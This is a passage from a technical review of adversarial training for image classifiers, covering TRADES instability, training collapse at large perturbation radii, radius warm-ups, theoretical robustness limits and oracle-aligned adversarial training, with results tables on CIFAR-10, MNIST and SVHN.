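The unstable network appears more robust than the regular one under PGD, but it has only half the regular network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Square finds far more adversarial examples than PGD on the unstable network, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

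Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the Square attack. They ran each setting ten times on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how many runs were unstable at each batch size.

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

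A low penalty weight, small batches and a high learning rate all make instability more likely. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, no run was unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, but all ten were unstable at 0.05. At $\beta = 1$, all three runs were still unstable when the learning rate was lowered during training.

The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at $\beta = 3$ or $6$. Zhang and colleagues recommended $\beta = 6$ for this dataset, and recent work such as *SORA* (2026) still uses it. The usual CIFAR-10 results for TRADES are therefore probably unaffected, and AutoAttack would reveal much of any overestimate.

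To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let $\delta_i$ be the change the attack has made to pixel value $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that value. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon - \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\big).$$

Under a limit of 8 brightness levels, a pixel value adds nothing to the FOSC sum if the attack has already moved it by 8 in the direction that raises the loss. If the attack has moved it by only 5 in that direction, it adds $3|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. A large sum means that the attack stopped where, judging by the gradient, it could still raise the loss. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped while accuracy under PGD changed little.

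At the same time, the gap between accuracy on clean and perturbed training images narrowed abruptly. In some epochs, the network classified more training images correctly after the attack than before it. The two-pixel example shows how a KL attack can have this effect. Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the perturbations from this attack.

Replacing the attack with ordinary PGD on the true label, while keeping the TRADES penalty, almost eliminated the instability. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.0%, about the same as in regular TRADES runs, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%. With AWP, all ten runs at $\beta = 3$ were unstable, compared with seven without it.

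The proposed remedy is to measure FOSC after every epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, Gaussian noise is added to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and the network from the affected epoch is never used as the final one. The idea came from runs that recovered without intervention, apparently after a difficult batch caused a large parameter update. On previously unstable seeds, the remedy raised mean AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.2% to 52.9%. Both resulting accuracies are close to those of regular runs.

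Li and colleagues didn't vary the training radius. Addepalli and colleagues trained a TRADES network at 16/255, and it doesn't show the same symptom. When the network was tested at that radius, the gradient-based attack GAMA-PGD lowered its accuracy to 10.1%, while the gradient-free attack Square lowered it only to 18.9%, so the network's gradients were useful to a strong attack. They may still have been misleading for the weaker ten-step attack that TRADES uses during training.

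## Why training can collapse at large radii

Training with TRADES at 16/255 makes the network much less robust, though it still classifies three quarters of clean images correctly. Fixed-radius training works better at 16/255, but at somewhat larger radii the network can fail to learn anything. When Ding and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, its clean accuracy was 10.9%, about chance level.

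Their warm-up prevents this by raising the radius linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs. They call the method PGDLS, for PGD with linear scaling. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up takes about a third of training. The table shows clean accuracy with and without it.

| Dataset and training radius | Full radius from the start | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 61.1% | 65.8% |
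| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 10.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 28/255 | 10.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 10.0% | 38.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.4% | 98.9% |

The collapsed networks at 28/255, 32/255 and 0.45 give every image the same label. On MNIST, this gives an accuracy above 10% because 11.35% of the test digits are 1s.

Between radii of 20/255 and 24/255, clean accuracy falls by 50 points without the warm-up and by 7 points with it. Ding and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so training could collapse at a different radius with another random seed.

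### The margin explanation

Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by comparing the training radius with the margin. Let $L(\delta)$ be an image's logit margin loss after a perturbation $\delta$, and let $\rho^*$ be the highest loss within the training radius $\varepsilon$ before a parameter update. Suppose the update lowers this worst-case loss. No perturbation within $\varepsilon$ now reaches $\rho^*$, although at least one did before, so the distance from the image to that loss level has grown.

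The margin is the distance to the level zero, which is the decision boundary. Theorem 3.1 of Ding and colleagues follows from comparing the two distances:

| Training radius | Worst-case loss before the update | What the update increases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the margin | $\rho^* = 0$ | The margin itself |
| Below the margin | $\rho^* \le 0$ | A lower bound on the margin |
| Above the margin | $\rho^* \ge 0$ | An upper bound on the margin |

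Raising an upper bound guarantees nothing about the margin. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional picture, which is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the attacker can change an image in only one direction and $L(\delta) = \delta - 3$, with distances in units of 1/255. The margin is 3, and at a training radius of 8 the loss is 5. An update could shift the loss curve or flatten it:

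$$L_{\text{shifted}}(\delta) = \delta - 4, \qquad L_{\text{flattened}}(\delta) = \tfrac23(\delta - 2).$$

Both updates lower the loss at radius 8 from 5 to 4. Shifting the curve raises the margin from 3 to 4, while flattening it reduces the margin to 2. The distance to the old loss level of 5 grows from 8 to 9 with the shift and to 9.5 with the flattening, so the upper bound rises more for the update that shrinks the margin.

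A smaller training radius limits how far the margin can shrink. At a radius of 2, the original worst-case loss is $-1$. An update to $L(\delta) = 3(\delta - 2.5)$ lowers it to $-1.5$ but still reduces the margin from 3 to 2.5. No update that lowers the worst-case loss can reduce the margin to 2 or less, because the boundary would then lie within the radius and the worst-case loss would be at least zero. So when the radius is below the margin, the theorem guarantees that the margin stays above the radius, but not that it grows.

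The theorem applies to the logit margin loss on a single image. Ding and colleagues argue that it also holds approximately for cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the soft logit margin loss. In practice, though, each training update is based on a whole batch of images.

On this account, a warm-up helps because the radius starts small and the margins can grow along with it. The theorem also suggests that training at a large fixed radius may fail to increase the margins of some images. Ding and colleagues see this in the l2 margins of the 500 CIFAR-10 training images they tracked. Most margins were near zero at the start and grew on average, both with a fixed radius of 2.5 and with MMA training. With the fixed radius, however, some stayed near zero throughout while others grew past 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05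 with the fixed radius, compared with 20.4% with MMA training. They conclude that fixed-radius training "gives up" on hard images.

### Where the margin explanation falls short

If nearly all margins start close to zero, then training radii of 4/255 and 8/255 also exceed the margin of nearly every image. The theorem gives no guarantee at either radius, yet Ding and colleagues trained successfully at every fixed radius up to 20/255. Xu and colleagues found that single training steps at 8/255 shrank the margins of almost 30% of the correctly classified images within reach of the attack. Training recovers from this at 8/255, and the theorem doesn't explain why it doesn't at 24/255.

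The warm-up doesn't keep the radius below the margins either. The network warmed up to 24/255 has 9.7% robust accuracy at that radius, so about nine in ten test images have margins smaller than the radius used for most of its training. Margins on training images are probably somewhat larger, but a radius above most margins evidently doesn't cause a collapse by itself.

The measured margins are weak evidence too. The network trained at 2.5 misclassifies about a third of the test images, so the 37.8% is probably in large part a count of errors. Nor does a warm-up change the result. On the first 1,000 test images, Ding and colleagues measured almost the same margins for the networks trained at 2.5 with and without it:

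| Training at an l2 radius of 2.5 | Clean accuracy | Mean margin | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full radius from the start | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| With warm-up | 66.0% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

If a bad start had kept the network from learning the hard images, a gentler start should have helped it learn some of them. The number of images the network fails to learn seems to depend on the final radius, regardless of how training reaches it. This problem is different from the collapse, since both of these networks trained successfully.

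### When a constant classifier is the best solution

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) treat the problem as one of optimisation in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They begin with linear classifiers and prove that, once the radius is large enough, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss, so the classifier gives the same output for every input.

Their smallest example has one input, $x = 1$, one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1 + \exp(\theta x))$. Without an attack, the loss falls steadily as $\theta$ becomes more negative. An attacker who can shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ will choose $1+\varepsilon$ if $\theta$ is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ if it is negative, so the worst-case loss is

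$$g_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\big(1 + \exp(\theta + \varepsilon|\theta|)\big).$$

At $\theta = 0$ this is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the radius. Its slope is $\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)$ just to the left of zero and $\tfrac12(1+\varepsilon)$ just to the right:

| Radius | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At a radius of 0.6, making $\theta$ negative still lowers the loss, but less than half as fast as without an attack. At a radius of 1.2, the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, because the attacker can change the input from 1 to $-0.2$, and relying on the input's sign then raises the loss.

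The same calculation works for a whole dataset. (The threshold in Liu and colleagues' proof depends on the weights, but for two classes we can find one that doesn't.) Take $N$ images with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a linear score $w \cdot x$. The average worst-case loss in the l-infinity norm is

$$\frac1N\sum_i \log\big(1 + \exp(-y_i\, w\cdot x_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big).$$

Near $w = 0$, the loss is about $\log 2 + \tfrac12(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot m)$, where $m = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$. Since $w \cdot m$ is at most $\|w\|_1\|m\|_\infty$, no small change to the weights from zero lowers the loss if $\varepsilon \ge \|m\|_\infty$. Because the loss is convex, $w = 0$ is then a global minimum.

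When the two classes are equally common, $m$ is half the difference between their average images. If those averages differ by at most 0.4 in every pixel, zero weights are optimal at any radius of 0.2 or more.

A more flexible classifier may still do well at such a radius. Suppose one class contains the two-pixel images $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the other contains $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Both classes average $(0.5, 0.5)$, so a linear classifier can do no better than a constant at any radius. A nonlinear classifier could withstand every perturbation smaller than 0.5.

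Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their theorem covers deep networks, whose loss is not convex. But a deep network starts training very close to a constant classifier. A network that gives each of ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.3026. Liu and colleagues measured an average loss for randomly drawn parameters of 2.3034 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.3071 under attack at 8/255. Training has to move away from this starting point, and a larger radius might make that harder.

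### Weak gradients early, unstable gradients late

To test this, Liu and colleagues followed the first 2,000 updates of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With a larger radius, the gradients were smaller, the parameters moved less and the training error fell more slowly. They saw the same pattern on MNIST. In the one-parameter example, the slope leading away from zero likewise drops from 0.5 to 0.2 as the radius grows to 0.6.

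A network can also get stuck permanently. If every ReLU unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the layers after it produce a constant, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. Liu and colleagues point out that adversarial training favours inactive units, because their output doesn't respond to perturbations. They say that whole layers usually become inactive when the network is narrow and the radius is large. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, networks with a quarter or an eighth of the usual width failed to train at a constant radius but gave competitive results with a warm-up.

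Later in training, the gradients become unstable. In the one-parameter example at a radius of 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ crosses zero, because the worst perturbation switches from one side to the other. For a network with a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

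Here $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case training loss, and the constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the gradient can change with the parameters and with the image. The last term doesn't shrink as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ approach each other, so even a tiny update can change the gradient by an amount proportional to the radius. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. As a result, gradient descent with a constant step size may never converge. In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradients were almost zero for ordinary training, while for adversarial training they were larger at larger radii.

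Liu and colleagues also checked that jumping perturbations were responsible. They moved a trained network's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found for each version. The perturbations were nearly identical when the parameters moved along a random direction, but quite different along the direction in which the loss curves most. The curvature at the end of training also increased with the radius, meaning that training found sharper minima. Adversarial weight perturbation is designed to avoid such minima, although they note that researchers disagree about how much sharpness harms accuracy on new images.

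Only the early effects can explain a collapse, because the late ones occur in networks that have already learned to classify. The evidence for the early effects is suggestive but indirect. For CIFAR-10, the largest radius Liu and colleagues list is 8/255, a third of the radius at which Ding and colleagues' network collapsed. Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiments went up to 0.4, much closer to the failure at 0.45.

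At that radius they also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Training worked over a narrower range of learning rates with a constant radius than with a radius warm-up. When they instead warmed up the learning rate over the first 10 epochs, the results were worse than with a radius warm-up at a final learning rate of 0.0001, and training sometimes failed to converge at 0.0003 and 0.001. So small early updates aren't enough by themselves, and the objective also needs to be easier at the start.

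### Starting from a smaller radius

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, also made the start of training easier, by using weights already trained at a smaller radius. When they started from random weights on MNIST, the training loss did not fall at radii above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made no major difference. They then trained a network at 0.4 for only five epochs, starting from weights trained at 0.3. It reached 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, while a network trained only at 0.3 had 15% robust accuracy at 0.4.

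On CIFAR-10 they started from a 50-layer residual network trained at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under 200-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the margin explanation. The network trained at 8/255 has 1% accuracy at 32/255, so when training resumed at 32/255, nearly every image had a margin below the new radius. The theorem guarantees nothing then, but the training loss still fell substantially.

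Starting from the weights of ordinary training didn't help, so starting far from a constant classifier isn't enough. A plausible reason is that an attack at a large radius can reverse almost every feature an ordinary network relies on. The quickest way to lower the loss is then to reduce the influence of those features, which moves the network back towards a constant output. A network trained at 8/255 already has some features that survive stronger attacks, and further training can build on them.

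Shaeiri and colleagues computed the adversarial loss on MNIST along the straight line from the initial to the final weights to see how the starting point affects training. When training started from random weights, the loss curve was convex at small radii but not at large ones, so there may be a barrier between the initial and final weights. When it started from weights trained at 0.3, the curve looked convex even at a larger radius. The loss at 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, which suggests that the second stage searches only among networks that are already robust at that radius. The plots are only suggestive, because gradient descent doesn't follow a straight line and there may be an easy route around a barrier on that line.

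The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 may be too high, since they come from PGD alone. Ding and colleagues trained a network at 32/255 with a warm-up. Its accuracy at that radius was 12.7% under direct PGD attacks, close to the 16% in the table, but fell to 6.9% when they added transfer attacks.

A falling training loss can also be misleading. Shaeiri and colleagues extended a network's training on MNIST from radius 0.3 to 0.5 and measured 80% robust accuracy at 0.5 with the attack they had used in training. That figure can't be real, because an attacker with that radius can turn every image the same grey. The network had learned to resist the weak attack used in training. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced its accuracy to 30%, and a version that used the actual gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The same attacks didn't lower the accuracy of the network trained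 at 0.4.

### Schedules for the radius

Two-stage training is an abrupt form of warm-up, and a gradual one can work equally well. When Shaeiri and colleagues raised the radius on MNIST from zero to 0.4 by 0.01 per epoch, the network reached 91% accuracy at 0.4. They also tried several linear and exponential schedules on CIFAR-10, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Ding and colleagues' linear warm-up worked on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 32/255. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the different results.

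A warm-up can also help at radii where training doesn't collapse, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared a constant radius with a linear warm-up. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest under any single one of their five attacks, at the training radius.

| Network and training radius | Constant: clean | Constant: robust | Warm-up: clean | Warm-up: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.4% | 80.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
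| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.8% | 41.4% | 76.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.4% | 42.7% | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255, periodic | 79.0% | 49.0% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

The periodic schedule in the last row divides 200 epochs into three periods, restarts the learning rate at the beginning of each, and combines the predictions of the three networks saved at the end of the periods. The warm-up version also restarts the radius from zero. The periodic schedule adds 6 points of robust accuracy even with a constant radius, and restarting the radius adds only 0.3 more. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining three networks or from restarting the learning rate. Some of this gain may not be real, since attacks on combined networks can be weaker.

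These schedules use one radius for all images at any given time. Ding and colleagues describe MMA training as scheduling the radius separately for each image. MMA training succeeded with a maximum radius of 32/255, while training with a fixed radius of 32/255 collapsed. A curriculum can also vary the strength of the attack rather than its radius, as Wang and colleagues did in 2019 by adjusting the number of PGD steps during training.

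### Different causes on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, training collapses because it fails to find a good solution, even though one exists. Shaeiri and colleagues could not lower the loss when training from random weights at a radius of 0.4, but reached 90% accuracy at that radius from a better starting point. Ding and colleagues trained successfully at 0.4 from random weights without a warm-up, using a learning rate ten times smaller, and failed only at 0.45. The radius at which training fails changes with the learning rate and the width of the network, which points to an optimisation problem. Weak early gradients are a good explanation for it.

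Adversarial training optimizes performance under attack at the training radius, and on CIFAR-10 the good solution may be hardly better than a constant classifier by that standard. The table gives the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' networks under attack at their own training radius. A constant classifier would score 10% in every row.

| Training radius | Clean | Direct PGD attacks | Transfer attacks added |
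|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255, no warm-up | 61.1% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| 24/255, warm-up | 58.4% | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| 28/255, warm-up | 50.1% | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| 32/255, warm-up | 38.8% | 12.7% | 6.9% |

Without a warm-up, training begins to collapse at about the radius where a successfully trained network stops outperforming one with constant output. Liu and colleagues' theorem describes the same change for linear classifiers. The network trained at 24/255 with a warm-up classifies 58% of clean images correctly, but this does not directly lower the fixed-radius objective, which counts only the loss at the worst perturbation.

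These are test accuracies, however, and training minimises cross-entropy on the training images. A constant classifier probably does not give the lowest possible training loss, since Shaeiri and colleagues lowered that loss at 32/255 by starting from robust weights. The most likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 collapse is therefore that leaving the constant solution would lower the loss only slightly, and that the early gradients are too weak to move the model away from it. Measuring those gradients at 20/255 and 24/255, on either side of the collapse, would test this directly.

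## Perturbations large enough to change what an image shows

Some of the difficulty of training at large radii comes from the images themselves, so no optimiser can remove it. Fixed-radius training requires the model to predict the original label for every perturbed image within the training radius, even when the radius is large enough that some of those images look to a person like another class.

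### Oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive perturbations

Addepalli and colleagues call the label that a person would give an image its oracle label, $O(x)$. They divide the images within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $x$ into two sets:

$$OI(x) = \{\hat{x} : \|\hat{x}-x\| \le \varepsilon,\; O(\hat{x}) = O(x)\}, \qquad OS(x) = \{\hat{x} : \|\hat{x}-x\| \le \varepsilon,\; O(\hat{x}) \neq O(x)\}.$$

A perturbation is oracle-invariant if it leads to the set $OI(x)$ and oracle-sensitive if it leads to $OS(x)$. In one example, a picture of a frog looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but ordinary adversarial training still labels it "frog".

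On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues regard perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible and find that those of 32/255 change the oracle label in many cases. At 16/255, some perturbations change the oracle label and others do not. The radius needed to change what an image shows also varies with its contrast. In their examples, low-contrast images change class at radii where high-contrast ones are still easy to recognise.

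Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network tend to be oracle-sensitive, while those computed on an ordinary network tend to look like noise. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a data model by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) about 90% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average predicts the label with over 99% accuracy, but shifting each by 0.06 reverses the prediction. The shift leaves the strong feature, which represents what a person sees, unchanged. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attacker has to change that feature to fool it.

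### Radii at which no classifier can succeed

MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with an l-infinity radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 11.35%, the share of the most common digit.

The network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.5 still had 14% to 20% accuracy under their strongest attack. This is above the maximum possible at that radius, so replacing every image with the grey square would have been a stronger attack than any they tried. When they repeated the training with a finer attack of 200 small steps, the final training loss was 1.2 instead of 0.6, and test accuracy under the training attack was 30% instead of 80%. They believe that a sufficiently accurate attack would make training at 0.5 impossible. Apparent success at such a radius is therefore evidence that the training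 attack is too weak.

Shaeiri and colleagues also asked how large the radius can be before even the best possible classifier does no better than chance. They prove that finding this classifier is NP-hard in general, even when the data distribution is fully known, but they solve two special cases.

In the simpler case, two equally common classes have spherical Gaussian distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $D$ apart. Assuming a continuous decision boundary, the lowest possible robust error under l2 attacks is

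$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\varepsilon - D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error reaches 50% when $\varepsilon = D/2$, half the distance between the centres.

The other case is closer to MNIST. Every pixel is black or white, and each matches the template for the image's class with the same probability, which is above one half. If the l-infinity radius is below 0.5, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white. The lowest robust error therefore equals the lowest ordinary error at every radius below 0.5, then jumps to 50% at 0.5. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, so rounding would work less well on them.

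### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can get both right. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distance between differently labelled training images in four datasets. The distance for SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, excludes three faulty images.

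| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106, or 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047, or 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090, or 23/255 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if all differently labelled images are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius $r$. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest image. This works because a perturbation of size $r$ leaves an image at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from every other. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the image datasets they studied.

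The distances also mean that, at a radius of 16/255, no perturbed frog in the CIFAR-10 training set coincides with a perturbed deer, so a network could in principle memorise "frog" for every perturbed copy, even those with deer-like features. The harm is more likely to show on new images, because a network that has learned to ignore deer-like features will recognise deer less reliably. The distances don't explain the collapse of fixed-radius training at 24/255, since that radius is also below 27/255.

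However, the existence of a robust classifier is weak evidence that a network can learn it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports the same smallest distance on MNIST, but copying the label of the nearest training image gave only 21.1% accuracy on the test images. In the l-infinity norm, one differing pixel can put two images of the same digit as far apart as images of two different digits. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best training radius on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the value suggested by class separation.

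The smallest distance also depends on the number of images. In samples of 10,000, Risse and colleagues found smallest distances of 0.88 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10, both larger than in the full training sets. More images would probably include closer pairs, so half the measured distance probably overestimates the limit for new data.

A single close pair hardly affects average accuracy, so the number of such pairs matters too. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this to derive a lower bound on robust error for two classes. They match as many images as possible with images of the other class no more than $2\varepsilon$ away, using each image only once. Any classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong. With 2,000 images per class and 400 such pairs, for example, the robust error is at least 400 out of 4,000,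 or 10%. They prove that the best possible classifier attains this bound.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under l-infinity attacks, the classes were too far apart for the bound to be informative. Under l2 attacks, the gap between the bound and the error of adversarially trained networks grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10, where training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5. That limit doesn't seem to come from the data, since Risse and colleagues found no differently labelled CIFAR-10 images closer than 3.61 in their sample, and Ding and colleagues trained on all ten classes at a radius of 2.5. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to more than two classes and to losses other than the error count.

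### What people see in perturbed images

All these limits concern the original labels, but a person may see a different class at perturbations well below them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct the perturbation. They also made some perturbed images by hand. They counted a perturbation as successful if at least about 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

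| l-infinity radius | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The percentages show that at 0.4, someone can redraw most digits as other digits. They don't measure how often an ordinary attack such as PGD would do so, because these perturbations were designed to change the digit. If the original pixels were exactly black or white, rounding would still recover the original digits from these images. High robust accuracy at 0.4 is therefore possible, but it may require a network to give answers that people would reject.

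Tramèr and colleagues found such a network, with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at 0.4, measured against the original labels. On images perturbed by up to 0.4, its labels matched the human labels for 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. People saw a new digit in 37% and 88% of these images, respectively, so a network that always kept the original label would have scored about the same. This complicates the MNIST comparison at 0.4, where MMA training scored 85.2% and TRADES almost zero, because part of the robustness measured there may come from keeping the original label after the digit has changed.

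Label changes also occur on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255, where Addepalli and colleagues assume there are none. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 perturbed test images that a leading robust network misclassified. Using answers from people and GPT-4, it classed 727 of them (about 7% of the whole test set) as invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or added an object of another class.

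If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full perturbed set would be 90.5%, close to the limit the same study predicts by extrapolating from networks of different sizes. The assumption about the other images is untested, and people make some mistakes even on unaltered 32-by-32 pictures. Still, an accuracy near 90% is well above the leading network's 75.3%, so ambiguous images explain only part of the remaining error at 8/255.

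### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

Addepalli and colleagues designed oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT) for radii such as 16/255, where only some perturbations change the oracle label. OA-AT builds on TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, but its main attack maximises the cross-entropy of the true label instead of the KL divergence.

The perturbation radius grows during training. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 16/255, it stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then rises linearly to 16/255 in the last epoch. Until the radius reaches 12/255, the method treats all perturbations as oracle-invariant and penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Beyond 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of training step.

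One kind is for oracle-sensitive perturbations. PGD first computes a perturbation $\hat\delta$ at a reference radius of at least 16/255, and clipping it to the current radius gives a smaller perturbation $\tilde\delta$. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\tilde\delta)\,\|\,\alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x+\hat\delta)\big).$$

The target mixes the clean prediction, weighted by $\alpha$, with the prediction on the more strongly perturbed image. For example, a network might give frog 80% and deer 10% on the clean image, and frog 20% and deer 70% after the larger perturbation. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is 68% frog and 22% deer, so the network may become somewhat less certain that the image shows a frog. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8 as the radius grows from 12/255 to 16/255.

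The other kind of step looks for perturbations that fool the network without changing what a person sees. Its attack maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta).$$

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how differently a neural network's intermediate layers respond to two images. The LPIPS term discourages perturbations that make the picture look different, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the same stretch of training. The target in these steps is the clean prediction alone.

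Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS separated oracle-sensitive perturbations from oracle-invariant ones when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with the usual choice, an ordinarily trained AlexNet. They therefore compute it using a running average of the weights of the network they are training, which requires no extra model.

### Results and ablations

The table compares OA-AT with the strongest baseline, TRADES with weight perturbation, on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under Square and Ray-S, two gradient-free attacks that Addepalli and colleagues consider oracle-invariant.

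| Network and method | Clean | 8/255, AutoAttack | 16/255, GAMA-PGD | 16/255, Square and Ray-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, baseline | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-18, OA-AT | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.7% | 29.6% |
| WRN-34-10, baseline | 85.4% | 56.2% | 23.7% | 30.9% |
| WRN-34-10, OA-AT | 85.3% | 58.0% | 26.9% | 35.3% |

OA-AT is more robust at both radii with almost the same clean accuracy. Over three runs of the small network, the standard deviations were below 0.2 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger network also gained 5.7 points under l2 attacks of size 1, which were not used in training. On SVHN, OA-AT raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.6% and accuracy at 12/255 from 30.7% to 34.3%.

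Addepalli and colleagues then removed parts of the method. This table shows accuracy for the small network on CIFAR-10, with GAMA-PGD as the attack unless stated otherwise.

| Version | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| No perceptual penalty | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| No mixed target | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
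| Neither | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Neither, radius fixed at 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |

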